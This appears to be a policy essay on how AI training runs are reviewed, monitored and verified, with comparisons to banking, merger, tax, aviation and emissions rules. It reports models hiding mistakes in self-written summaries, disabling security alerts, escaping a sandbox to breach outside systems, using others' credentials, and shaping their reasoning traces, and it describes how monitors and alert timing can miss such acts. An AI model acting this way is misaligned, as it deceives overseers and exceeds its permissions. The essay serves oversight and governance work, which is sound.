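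A small percentage can still be a lot of training. The reviewer guesses that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens. If access to the CoT changed 1% of the affected scores, up to 1% × 1.5% × 10^13 = 1.5 billion tokens would have carried the unwanted pressure. The reviewer thinks this could plausibly exceed the RL in almost all the published research on how quickly such pressure damages monitoring. OpenAI's own experiments, nearly all of which had more affected samples than any of the released models, produced no substantial change in the properties it measured. But they did not measure how often a model mentions a goal it would rather hide.

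An engineer could check for this error before a run by putting a unique nonsense phrase in the reasoning of a test attempt, then searching for it in everything the grader receives. Comparing the grader's scores with and without the reasoning would be a weaker test. According to the review, even two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time because their prompts differ slightly, which would hide an effect of 1%.

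### While the run is under way

Once the run starts, its logs record which commands the model executes, which machines it contacts and what it writes. The logs can contradict the form, for instance by showing outside traffic from a job described as offline.

The model's own account is less dependable than a network log. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work because their context window (the text a model can take in at once) is limited. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that during training of the GPT-5.6 series, several instances put instructions into these summaries to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour from the user. OpenAI discovered this on 9 July 2026. OpenAI's account of measuring alignment describes another case, in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled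 the security alerts.

For sensitive jobs, OpenAI now compares an agent's transcript with network logs and other records from outside the conversation. An investigating AI agent can also read the whole history of a suspicious job and run code in isolation to test what happened. This should catch some cases where the transcript looks innocent, but only if the job can't alter the outside records.

Monitors that read the CoT also depend on its accuracy. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said a model's reasoning isn't always an accurate picture of its motives. OpenAI also believes that its advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their CoT reveals, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*. The company tests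 its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, but it hasn't published detection rates, so outsiders can't tell whether a run with no alerts was safe or the monitors missed something.

NDTV Profit reports that when a monitor flags a training attempt, OpenAI keeps the attempt in the training data and leaves its reward unchanged, so that the model has no incentive to hide its misconduct from the monitor. Training can therefore go on reinforcing behaviour that OpenAI has already detected. Staff then have to decide whether to change or pause the run, and OpenAI tracks how the number of flags changes across training steps partly to help them decide.

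### How much time a warning gives

Whether monitoring can prevent harm depends on how fast the harm happens. The following figures are all OpenAI's own, published between August and November 2026.

| Event | OpenAI's figure | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Alert in a replay of the July incident | About 30 minutes | The agents' first escape from the sandbox |
| Alert in the September incident | Within 15 minutes | The model's breach of its isolation |
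| Start of human review in September | 3 minutes | The alert |
| Deadline for staff to rule out a false alarm or pause the job | 30 minutes | A highest-priority alert |
| End of further model output | At most 35 seconds | An instruction to stop |

In the replay, OpenAI ran its improved monitors on the behaviour it had recorded in July, and they raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. If staff had then taken the full half hour to decide, they could have stopped the job about an hour after the escape and more than 29 hours before the breach. During the real incident, OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on those evaluations, according to Diario TI, so almost any working monitor would have been an improvement.

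The replay shows that the system could recognise an incident OpenAI already knew about. Nobody outside the company has published a validation of it, and NDTV Profit cautions that it doesn't establish that OpenAI would detect every similar incident in time.

Someone also has to respond to the alert. False alarms have kept OpenAI from running urgent alerts around the clock for every job. According to Diario TI, only alerts from frontier training can reach a responder at any hour. Alerts from most other work reach people only during working hours, and internal Codex traffic triggers no such alerts. The July incident happened during an evaluation. If agents escaped from a similar evaluation at 6 p.m. on a Friday and staff returned at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours would pass, about twice the warning time in the replay. Some critical alerts can already pause a job automatically, and OpenAI is working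 on a safeguard that would pause a job whenever nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

The September figures come from a live training run, which makes them better evidence than the replay. But the alert came after the model had reached the internet and contacted an outside chatbot, so the quick response could only limit what happened next. Some harmful actions are over in seconds, too soon for a 15-minute alert to prevent them. In another incident that Financial Express describes, a model had correctly answered a question about lakes but needed a web citation, so it uploaded its file to the internet to have something to cite. Permissions set before the run can prevent an upload like that.

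The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to decide to stop, and CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the underlying process may keep running after Control Room has cut off the model's output. A program the model had already launched could presumably continue too, unless something else stopped it. OpenAI hasn't published independent tests of the system or figures on how often it has used it. If Control Room fails, it sensibly denies every request for model output in frontier research until it recovers.

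OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it covers, but this also varies a lot between jobs. If half of Model M's 3×10^25 FLOP went into generating attempts, monitoring would add about 3×10^24 FLOP, or 10% of the whole run. A company that can pay for the run can afford this, but the added compute is a good reason not to monitor thousands of trivial fine-tunes in the same way.

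### After the run

Checkpoint tests provide the only direct evidence of how training changed the model. They come too late to prevent anything the model did during training, but early enough to stop its release or keep staff from giving it more access.

Fixed tests mostly look for failures that somebody has already thought of. So OpenAI also gives a new model real conversations from earlier use, with personal details removed, and observes how it continues them. When a task uses tools, another language model imitates their responses, using a snapshot of the files and a record of what the tools returned the first time. The new model can then take actions that weren't in the original conversation without affecting real systems. But an inconsistent imitated response can show the model that the setting is artificial.

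Rare behaviour is also hard to find this way. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, a test with 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of showing it. Testers would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance. OpenAI's auditor agents, which search for failures deliberately, have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Deliberate searching is good at showing that a failure is possible, but it can't measure how often the failure will happen in ordinary use.

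Testing a finished model can also miss effects on later models. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, so a flaw in one model's reasoning could pass to its successors. Redwood adds that rewarding a model's answers can change its CoT even when no grader has access to it. A developer that followed the policy strictly could therefore still produce a model that is harder to monitor. Testing monitorability after every large RL run is therefore more useful than a rule that applies only when graders have access to the CoT.

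### What an outsider can check

Everything so far relies on the developer's own records. Redwood Research's review finds that the strength of the case in the May disclosure depends on how much readers trust OpenAI. If they assume that missing facts would support OpenAI, the case looks very reasonable. If they ignore claims OpenAI gives no evidence for, it looks somewhat worse. If they assume that OpenAI selected facts to reassure them, it is "absolutely not convincing".

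The problem remained even though OpenAI cooperated and added information to its post that answered the reviewer's most important questions. Because the figure is commercially sensitive, the company didn't publish how much RL compute it had used, which the reviewer considered the most important missing fact. Staff also told him they thought his scenario about hidden goals was unlikely, but they couldn't share their reasons.

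Outsiders with more access can do better. Diario TI reports that METR and Redwood spent three weeks testing an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring and found gaps in its coverage, most of which OpenAI says it has fixed. But a regulator may want evidence that doesn't depend on a company choosing to let outsiders in.

#### What a cloud provider can see

If a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider can observe some of what the chips do without reading the developer's data. It knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long. It may also be able to measure the chips' power use and the traffic between them. Workload classification uses these signals to estimate whether a job is training a model or running one. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes that providers keep records for regulators and help verify what their customers do.

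Pretraining is comparatively easy to recognise. Thousands of chips work in step for weeks and exchange large amounts of data after each batch, because every chip needs the updated weights. In ordinary use of a model, by contrast, small groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and answer requests independently, and the load rises and falls with demand.

RL combines generating text with updating weights. The model generates attempts by the same process it uses to answer customers, and the chips update the weights only after those attempts are scored. The new weights then go back to the machines that generate text, and the cycle repeats.

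Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6 (the 6 in C ≈ 6·P·D). If a run trains once on every token it generates, generation accounts for only a quarter of the operations. But it can take up most of the time, because models generate tokens one at a time, which uses chips inefficiently. If the chips reach 5% of peak speed during generation and 40% during training, generation takes up about 73% of the chip time (2/0.05 = 40 units, against 6/0.4 = 15). Many developers also run the two stages on separate machines, and a provider that saw only the generating machines could easily mistake the run for ordinary use.

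Regular delivery of new weights suggests that a run is training a model, since a company serving customers has little reason to replace its model every few minutes. A developer can make these deliveries harder to detect by training a small set of add-on weights and sending only those. It could also generate text with one provider and update the weights with another. If it owns all its chips, no independent provider sees any of the run.

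Even classifying a run correctly reveals only part of what it does. A provider that identified OpenAI's affected runs as RL would still not have known that a grader could read the chain of thought.

#### Proofs based on saved checkpoints

To check the reward or the data, an outsider needs evidence about the computation itself. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to get it in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights in their memory. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights, but the developer can't later produce different weights that match it. The developer would save checkpoints, the code, the training data, and the order in which the data was used.

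An inspector could then choose a recorded fingerprint and ask the developer to show which run produced those weights. The inspector would start from a saved checkpoint, repeat the recorded steps and check whether they produce the next checkpoint. Repeating the whole run would be too expensive, so the inspector would repeat only a few of these segments, chosen at random. If the developer has falsified 100 of a run's 1,000 segments, repeating ten gives about a 65% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.9^10). If the developer has falsified only one segment, the chance is 1%.

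*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) focuses on proving which data a developer used. One of its methods relies on memorisation. A model usually predicts examples it has just trained on slightly better than similar examples it hasn't seen. If a checkpoint shows no such advantage on the data the developer says it used most recently, the developer's account is suspect.

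These ideas fit ordinary training better than RL, because in RL the model creates much of the data during the run through random choices, and its tools may respond differently the next day. To make a run repeatable, the developer would have to save every attempt, with the tools' responses and the scores. An inspector could then rerun the reward code on a sample of attempts and check that it gave the same scores. This would expose a grader that could read the CoT, as long as the inspector saw exactly what the grader received.

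Even honest repetitions of a training run don't match perfectly, because chips can round numbers differently. The inspector therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest developer might hide a small change among them. The inspector also needs access to valuable code and data, which probably means working in a secure facility that both sides trust.

A more basic limitation is that proving how one model was trained doesn't prove that the developer trained no others. Shavit's scheme therefore also requires a reliable record of who owns the relevant chips, so that inspectors can check chips the developer hasn't volunteered.

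*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes how such methods could be combined in six largely independent layers, including security features built into chips, separate devices that monitor the chips, and human sources such as whistleblowers. If one layer fails, another may still reveal a violation. But Baker and colleagues caution that much of the technology has yet to be built or properly tested. Whistleblower protection is an exception because it needs no new hardware. An employee may also know why a team chose a particular description, which chips cannot record.

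#### Checking Model M

An outsider checking Model M's run today would depend mostly on what the developer chose to share. A cloud provider could confirm roughly how many chips the job used and whether the machines contacted the internet, and it might recognise the job as RL. But it couldn't tell whether the model had earned its rewards by fixing programs or by tampering with the tests.

With fingerprints and saved attempts, an inspector could check the reward code. The inspector could also detect whether the developer had split one run into three, because the weights at the end of one run would match the weights at the start of the next. But the developer has to set up this record-keeping before training begins. If it saves only the finished weights, nobody can later reconstruct which attempts the run rewarded.

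## How other regulated fields deal with relabelling

AI lawmakers have had only a few years to see how developers respond to triggers. Banks, merging companies and taxpayers have been subject to similar rules for decades, so there is a long record of how people avoid a duty by dividing or redescribing what they do, and how well regulators have managed to stop them.

### Splitting a bank deposit

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, a threshold the Treasury set in 1972. A customer could try to avoid a report by depositing $9,000 twice, but in 1987 the Treasury began requiring banks to add related transactions together, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor.

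*Aggregation*, the current rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, treats all of a bank's domestic branches as one institution. If the bank knows that several transactions on one business day are by or for the same person, it must treat them as one, regardless of why the customer made more than one.

A customer can still spread the deposits over several days. A separate rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Structured transactions*, therefore forbids people to arrange transactions to evade reports. It covers transactions "in any amount", at any number of banks and on any number of days, but only when the customer arranged them for that purpose.

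| A shopkeeper's cash deposits | Does the bank add them up? | Is it illegal structuring? |
|---|---|---|
| $6,000 at each of two branches on Monday | Yes, if it knows they are for the same person | Only if the shopkeeper meant to evade a report |
| $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday, to avoid a report | No | Yes |
| $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday, because the shop's insurance covers only $10,000 in cash | No | No |

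The last two rows look identical on a bank statement, and the government has handled such cases badly. The inspector general who oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited a sample of these investigations in TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). Auditors could tell where the money came from in 278 investigations, and in 91% of those it was legally obtained, according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. In 231 of the legal-source cases, the auditors also found no tax violation, yet the government kept $17.3 million, ABA Banking Journal (2017) reports.

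Investigators mainly used civil forfeiture, which lets the government take property without convicting its owner. According to TIGTA, owners had to prove their innocence, and many gave up. In October 2014 the IRS stopped pursuing such seizures when the money came from a legal source, and Congress wrote a similar limit into law in 2019. The audit shows that investigators spent most of their effort on people the law wasn't meant to catch, though these people may still have broken it by structuring their deposits, since it applies to honest money too.

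Banks and other institutions filed about 167 million of these reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and GAO found that law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4% of them through the main government portal. If the Treasury had adjusted the reporting threshold for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and institutions would have filed at least 90% fewer reports each year since 2014. Some institutions also found the aggregation rules unclear, and some law enforcement agencies found large combined reports on unrelated people useless.

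Requiring banks to file reports may deter money launderers even if nobody reads the reports. GAO's *Money Laundering* (1993), a testimony, noted that the reporting law had forced launderers to find other routes, such as smuggling cash abroad or using businesses other than banks. That made laundering harder, but it also moved some of it to places where the banks couldn't see it.

In September 2026 the Treasury was considering raising the reporting threshold, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). The same month it renewed an order that lowers the threshold to $1,000 for money services businesses, such as cheque cashers, in parts of Texas and New Mexico. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) adds that the Treasury is encouraging these businesses to report transactions that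 seem designed to stay under $1,000. A lower threshold catches smaller transactions, but people can still split transactions to stay under it.

### Mergers and the purpose of a deal

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act, companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the US antitrust agencies and wait before completing it. Under one of the act's rules, the agencies disregard any transaction or device that companies use to avoid filing, and apply the law to "the substance of the transaction".

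The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) gives the example of an owner who sells a chain of 20 hardware stores to one buyer through five contracts of $12 million each, on five successive days. Each contract is below the example's filing threshold of $50 million (before adjustment), but the rule treats them as a single $60 million purchase because the parties seem to have split the sale to avoid filing. A developer who split a training run to avoid review would be doing much the same thing, and the rule deals with such splitting without a formula.

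In 2016 Toshiba needed money from the sale of its medical subsidiary before its financial year ended on 31 March, and Canon couldn't complete an ordinary purchase in time. Toshiba sold the voting shares to a specially created company for $900, and sold Canon a single non-voting share plus options for about $6 billion. Neither sale required a merger filing on its own. Canon filed later, received clearance and exercised its options to take control.

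Canon and Toshiba each paid $2.5 million to settle with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC 2019). The combined $5 million was less than 0.1% of the purchase price, which doesn't seem like much of a deterrent, although both companies also had to set up compliance programmes.

In the FTC's view, Toshiba's understandable reason for hurrying didn't matter, because the benefit it wanted came from delaying the filing. Companies don't break the rule if they choose a structure for an unrelated reason, such as a tax saving, and it happens to remove the duty to file. The agency later put this as a "but for" test of whether the parties would have chosen the same structure if they hadn't had to file and wait.

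The FTC has also become less willing to say in advance which deals comply. Its staff had advised since 2003 that a special dividend paid before a merger could never count as an avoidance device. The FTC withdrew that advice because it thought a bright-line rule was inappropriate, and its staff decline to say whether the rule against avoidance covers a particular deal. This makes the rule harder to design around, but it also leaves honest companies unsure whether their deals comply.

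In *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), the law firm HSF Kramer doubts that one question can settle these cases. It gives the example of two companies that each take 49% of a new joint company and let an unrelated third party hold 2%. The joint company may then escape a test based on the size of the buyer. The two companies chose the shares to avoid filing, but the firm argues that if they intend the third party to keep its 2%, the structure is real and the agencies have no reason to disregard it. It would be more suspicious if the buyer paid in full before clearance, or if ownership changed hands soon after clearance.

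HSF Kramer describes enforcement as sporadic. In the late 1980s the agencies pursued investors who had investment banks buy shares on their behalf. In a later case, the construction company Beazer bought $14.8 million of another company's shares, just under the $15 million threshold at the time, and used a partnership to buy more. Beazer paid $760,000 in 1992. These were fairly clear cases, so they reveal little about how less clear ones would be decided.

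#### What an anti-avoidance rule can't reach

The merger rule determines which transaction the agencies should examine, but it doesn't make that transaction reportable. The FTC accepts that an investor who buys shares worth less than the threshold breaks no rule, even if they chose the amount to avoid review, because the purchase really is below the threshold.

In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion to license technology from Groq, a company that makes chips for running AI models, and hired Groq's founder and core engineers. The FTC's merger office has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) rules, and the HSR Act doesn't cover hiring, so the companies didn't file for merger review. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that the department is looking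 into whether the companies chose this structure to avoid review.

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal argue that Groq's technology is worth much less to other buyers without the people who developed it. HSF Kramer replies that Groq still operates and can license its technology to anyone, so the deal was described accurately. If the firm is right, the problem is how the rules define what companies must report, and an anti-avoidance rule can't fix that. The FTC's chairman has said that no "one-size-fits-all rule" can define when such deals need a filing, according to Mondaq's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions In Tech Industry*. The agencies can still challenge an unreported merger, but by then the staff have moved and the companies have shared their plans.

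### Tax and economic substance

Tax law has the longest experience with this problem. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held 1,000 shares in another firm. She wanted to sell those shares for herself without paying dividend tax. She set up a new company, moved the shares into it, and dissolved it within days, which passed the shares to her. The steps fitted the statute's definition of a corporate reorganisation, which was taxed more lightly.

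In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to treat a transfer of shares through a new company as a reorganisation, because the company had done no other business and nobody had meant it to. The Court also affirmed that people may reduce their taxes by lawful means. HSF Kramer relies on a similar remark by Judge Learned Hand when it defends companies that structure deals to avoid filing. Hand made the remark when he ruled against Gregory in the court of appeals.

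Courts developed the economic substance doctrine for 75 years before Congress put it into the tax code in 2010. A transaction now has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. If a transaction fails this test, the penalty is 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer didn't disclose the relevant facts. Disclosure would save $2 million on a $10 million underpayment, so a taxpayer who isn't sure about a scheme has a good reason to disclose it.

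Uncertainty remained after the 2010 law, because it applies only where the doctrine is "relevant" and Congress left the courts to decide when that is. A federal court in Colorado decided in 2023 that this required no separate inquiry, and the Tax Court decided in 2025 that it did. Such doubts may well make tax advisers more cautious, which is partly the aim, but a business with an ordinary transaction can also pay for a lot of legal advice without getting a definite answer.

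### "Research" as an exemption

Whaling offers a close parallel to a research exemption. International rules allow countries to kill whales for science, and Yew and colleagues cite an account of Japan using this exemption to kill about 330 whales a year. Australia challenged a later Japanese programme before the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2014 that the programme's permits were not "for purposes of scientific research".

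The court reached this decision by comparing the programme's design and results with its stated aims, without relying on officials' motives. Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales since 2005 and could point to two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine whales. This kind of test could expose a false research label without a confession, but it took years to apply. Japan then designed another research programme. In 2019 it left the International Whaling Commission and openly resumed commercial whaling.

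Most research on dangerous pathogens is clearly science, so the trigger for review has to separate risky experiments from ordinary ones. Under a 2012 US policy, a project needed extra oversight only if it involved at least one of 15 named agents and toxins and at least one of seven kinds of experimental effect. In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services added a framework based mainly on effects. It applied to research reasonably anticipated to create or use a potential pandemic pathogen, of any species, that had been made more transmissible or more virulent.

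This closed the gap for dangerous microbes that weren't on the list, but it required funders to predict the result of an experiment. The best-known dispute concerned bat coronaviruses that the EcoHealth Alliance, a US non-profit, studied with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In one experiment, mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded the work, said in 2021 that the framework hadn't covered the project because nobody had shown that these bat viruses could infect humans. Critics such as Senator Rand Paul called the work "gain of function", a term scientists can use to mean giving an organism almost any new or stronger ability.

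Both descriptions could be accurate, because the official category was much narrower than the phrase. NIH had also attached a simpler condition to the grant, requiring a report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. NIH said EcoHealth hadn't reported promptly, and EcoHealth disputed this. So even a numerical threshold led to an argument, though a narrower one about what had happened in the laboratory.

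A 2024 US policy combined broader lists of agents with lists of effects. The day before it was due to take effect in May 2025, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told officials to replace the policy. His order defined this research by its possible outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful or helping it to resist treatment. American policy has moved towards defining research by its effects without abandoning lists of agents, which are still useful because a researcher can check them before starting.

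### Boeing and an existing function

The Boeing 737 MAX case includes a document in which staff chose a description to reduce scrutiny, unlike any of the six AI cases examined earlier. The MAX was legally an update of an aircraft that regulators had first approved in 1967, and Boeing wanted airlines to be able to retrain their pilots without expensive simulator sessions. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator sessions.

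The Boeing 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing staff warned in notes from a June 2013 meeting that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it externally as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system, and to keep using the name MCAS internally. A Boeing employee authorised to act on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed. The House transportation committee published these details in its final report on the aircraft in September 2020.

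The description became less accurate in 2016, when Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the horizontal tail per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could act on a reading from a single sensor. It contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

The committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots, and that the FAA's oversight had failed. The label made it easier for people to treat MCAS as familiar when they should have asked what it could do. But the label didn't cause the crashes by itself, since the software would have been dangerous under any name and the FAA knew that MCAS existed.

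Congress responded in December 2020 with something close to a function-based trigger. Manufacturers must now give the FAA details of any system that operates critical flight controls, or changes the aircraft's path or speed, without a command from the crew. They can no longer avoid this by calling the system an extension of an old one. Congress also tightened oversight of company employees who act for the FAA, because a better definition is of little use if the person applying it wants the aircraft approved.

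### Volkswagen and a recognisable test

US law has prohibited "defeat devices" since long before Volkswagen used them. It defines them by their function, which is to weaken a vehicle's emission controls in normal driving. Seven makers of truck engines paid $83.4 million in penalties over such devices in 1998. But regulators mostly tested cars in a laboratory, using a driving pattern that manufacturers knew in advance.

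Volkswagen's software used signals such as steering position, speed and air pressure to recognise an emissions test. It turned the emission controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in September 2015. The test failed even though it measured what the car did, because the software changed the car's behaviour during testing.

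Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by attaching portable equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen offered regulators other explanations for more than a year, and admitted the truth only after the regulators threatened not to approve its next models. In 2017 it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties. The EPA added tests that it didn't describe to manufacturers in advance, and the EU began requiring emissions tests on the road.

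These changes are useful precedents for testing AI models, with one important difference. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised the test, so investigators could look for the code and for people who knew about it. A model may learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it, in which case investigators would not find an engineer who was responsible.

### Precise rules and rules about substance

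Precise thresholds are easy to apply but also easy to avoid by splitting a transaction. Regulators can catch the simplest splits by adding up the parts, without asking about motives. Rules about substance or purpose cover arrangements that no list anticipated, but someone has to investigate each case, and the people affected may not know how the rule applies to them until a court decides. Cash reporting, merger control and tax law all use a precise rule for most cases and a broader one for arrangements designed to get around it.

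A vague rule is easier to justify if being wrongly caught means only an extra review. When merger agencies look past a deal's formal structure at the outset, the result is usually a filing and a delay. The case for clear wording is stronger when a mistake can bring heavy penalties, as it did when the IRS could take a shop's money after misjudging the owner's deposits.

The comparison with these fields is weakened by differences in oversight and reporting. Tax and antitrust agencies have long-established powers to demand records, and aviation regulators can refuse to certify an aircraft. No AI regulator has comparable experience or routine access to training runs. Banking rules also rely on the bank to report a customer who splits deposits, whereas a developer that trains a model on its own chips describes its own work, and no third party reports on it.

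AI also changes faster than these other fields. The threshold for reporting cash transactions has lasted more than 50 years, and inflation has made it stricter but not meaningless. More efficient training methods have weakened compute thresholds within a few years. Courts took decades to work out what economic substance meant in tax law, and an AI rule that took as long to interpret might by then refer to methods nobody uses.

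There are also far fewer frontier developers than taxpayers or bank customers, so courts will have few cases from which to develop a substance rule. Each developer also has the money to contest an unfavourable interpretation. But the small number removes one of the main reasons for crude thresholds, because an AI regulator could realistically know every large developer and ask each about its work, which the Treasury can't do with everyone who deposits cash.

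## Review designs that hold up when the description changes, and their cost

If Model M's developer wanted review rules that didn't depend on how the team described a training run, it could get close in several ways. Each has a weakness, so the developer would probably combine some of them.

### Deciding which runs are covered

The simplest change is to reverse the default, so that every run needs a review unless the team shows that it fits an exemption on a short list. A run that nobody has thought about then waits instead of going ahead. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a strict version of this for large models, based on how the US government certifies types of aircraft. A company couldn't start training without a regulator's authorisation, which would specify the model, the timeline, the expected growth in capabilities and the security measures. The proposal still uses a compute threshold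 to decide which models are covered, which it acknowledges may be a poor filter. It also identifies unsanctioned internal use as a major enforcement problem.

A reversed default fails through its exemptions. If the list includes "research" or "minor updates", review again depends on how teams label their runs. Teams will also keep asking for new exemptions because each one saves them work. Exemptions hold up better when they are based on facts that others can check, such as "less than 10^23 FLOP, no code execution and no network", though even that one would exempt a small fine-tune on insecure code.

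A developer can also require a review when any one of several triggers is met. A run might need a review if the model's total compute passes 10^26 FLOP, if the model can run code and reach a network, or if it passes an alert score in a test. A team would have to avoid all three triggers to escape review. If each trigger independently caught 70% of the runs that deserve a review, together they would catch about 97% (1 − 0.3^3). But if each also independently flagged 5% of harmless runs, together they would flag about 14% (1 − 0.95^3).

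The 97% figure is optimistic because triggers tend to miss the same runs. For example, all three would miss the insecure-code fine-tune. Joining conditions with "and" catches fewer runs. Under OpenAI's reading of its framework for GPT-5.3-Codex, a second condition removed the need for a set of safeguards.

### Following a model through its changes

Splitting a training run avoids review only if each part is assessed without counting the earlier ones. A developer can prevent this by keeping a record of model lineage, which lists, for every saved version, the versions it came from, the compute each step used, the models that generated its training data and the date of the last full review. A new review is due when compute or measured behaviour has changed by more than a set amount since the last fully reviewed version. With a limit of 20% on added compute, the first third of Model M's run would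 add 12.5% and not trigger a review. The second third would bring the total to 25% and trigger one. Because the team has to budget for that compute in advance, the review could happen before the second third starts.

Parentage can be hard to establish, though. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a developer that uses a large model to discover a better architecture, then trains a second model on that architecture with much less compute. The second model uses an idea from the first, but none of its weights or data. They ask whether it should count as a descendant, and whether the answer changes if people also contributed to the discovery. If it does count, nearly every new model at a company whose models do much of the research will be a descendant of every earlier one, and the record of parentage will no longer be useful for sorting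 them.

Another design requires a review whenever somebody gives a model new tools, new users or a new purpose, or switches off its safeguards, even if no training is involved. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows why safeguards belong on the list. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the model's safeguards across many kinds of request, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI says it fixed the problem and that other outside testers confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration. AISI had therefore reviewed different safeguards from the ones OpenAI launched.

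A rule like this can miss changes that don't alter any individual model. In another of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a very capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Connecting them could create a serious risk, so a new connection between models should count as new access. "Purpose" is also a description that the team writes, so it works better as an extra reason for a review than as the only one.

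### Taking the choice away from the team

A developer can compute the trigger from the job's configuration instead of asking the team to categorize the run. When someone submits a job, a program reads the starting weights, the chip budget, the list of tools and the network permissions, and looks up the model's lineage. If the job meets any of the conditions for review, the program holds it until a reviewer releases it. A system like OpenAI's Control Room would be a natural place for this check.

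The program can only apply conditions that somebody has written as code. It can detect that a job gives the model a terminal, but it can't easily determine whether the model could earn its reward by tampering with the tests. Configurations can also describe a job's isolation incorrectly, so the developer still has to compare them with logs. And teams will learn which settings cause a delay, so somebody has to keep revising the conditions.

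A person can handle the questions the program can't. This person should work outside the team, have no stake in its launch date, and write down a reason for each decision. An auditor can then sample the runs that got no review and compare the reasons with what the runs did. Written reasons also make deliberate relabelling riskier, since they leave a record of what the team told the person classifying the run.

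The classifier still gets most of the facts from the team and may come to adopt the team's view, as the regulator's delegate at Boeing did with MCAS. The risk is greater if both report to the same executives.

### Catching what gets through

An anti-avoidance clause, like those in merger and tax law, lets a reviewer disregard how a team divided or described its work if the team did so to escape a review. The clause adds almost no work until somebody invokes it, but nobody can invoke it until somebody notices the arrangement.

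Colleagues are the people most likely to notice a mislabelled run. California's SB 53 protects employees who report violations of the act and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may leave out an engineer who just works next to the run.

Outside reviewers also depend on staff who feel free to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.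 Nobody has said that the dispute involved a misclassified run, but an employee who discovered one would face the same uncertainty about what they may disclose. A useful protection would name the people employees can tell and explicitly allow them to share the job's configuration.

### Model M under these designs

The table assumes factual exemptions, a 20% limit on compute added since the last full review, and a terminal that Model M didn't have before this run.

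| Description | Default review, "or" triggers, lineage or configuration check | New tools, access or purpose | Outside classifier | Anti-avoidance clause | Staff protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update to Model M | Review | Review, because the terminal is new | Has to ask what changed | Applies if the team chose the word to escape | A colleague can report the new tools |
| Research experiment | Review | Same | Has to ask about tools and compute | Same | Helps most if staff start using the model for ordinary work |
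| Internal tool | Review | Same, with another review before staff get access | Has to ask how the team is training it | Same | A colleague can report the training run |
| Fine-tuning run of 3×10^25 FLOP | Review | Review, because the terminal is new | Should notice the size and ask for the method | Applies if the team left out RL to escape | A colleague can report that it is RL |
| RL past 10^26 FLOP, with terminal and network | Review | Same | Can decide at once | Nothing to correct | Nothing to report |

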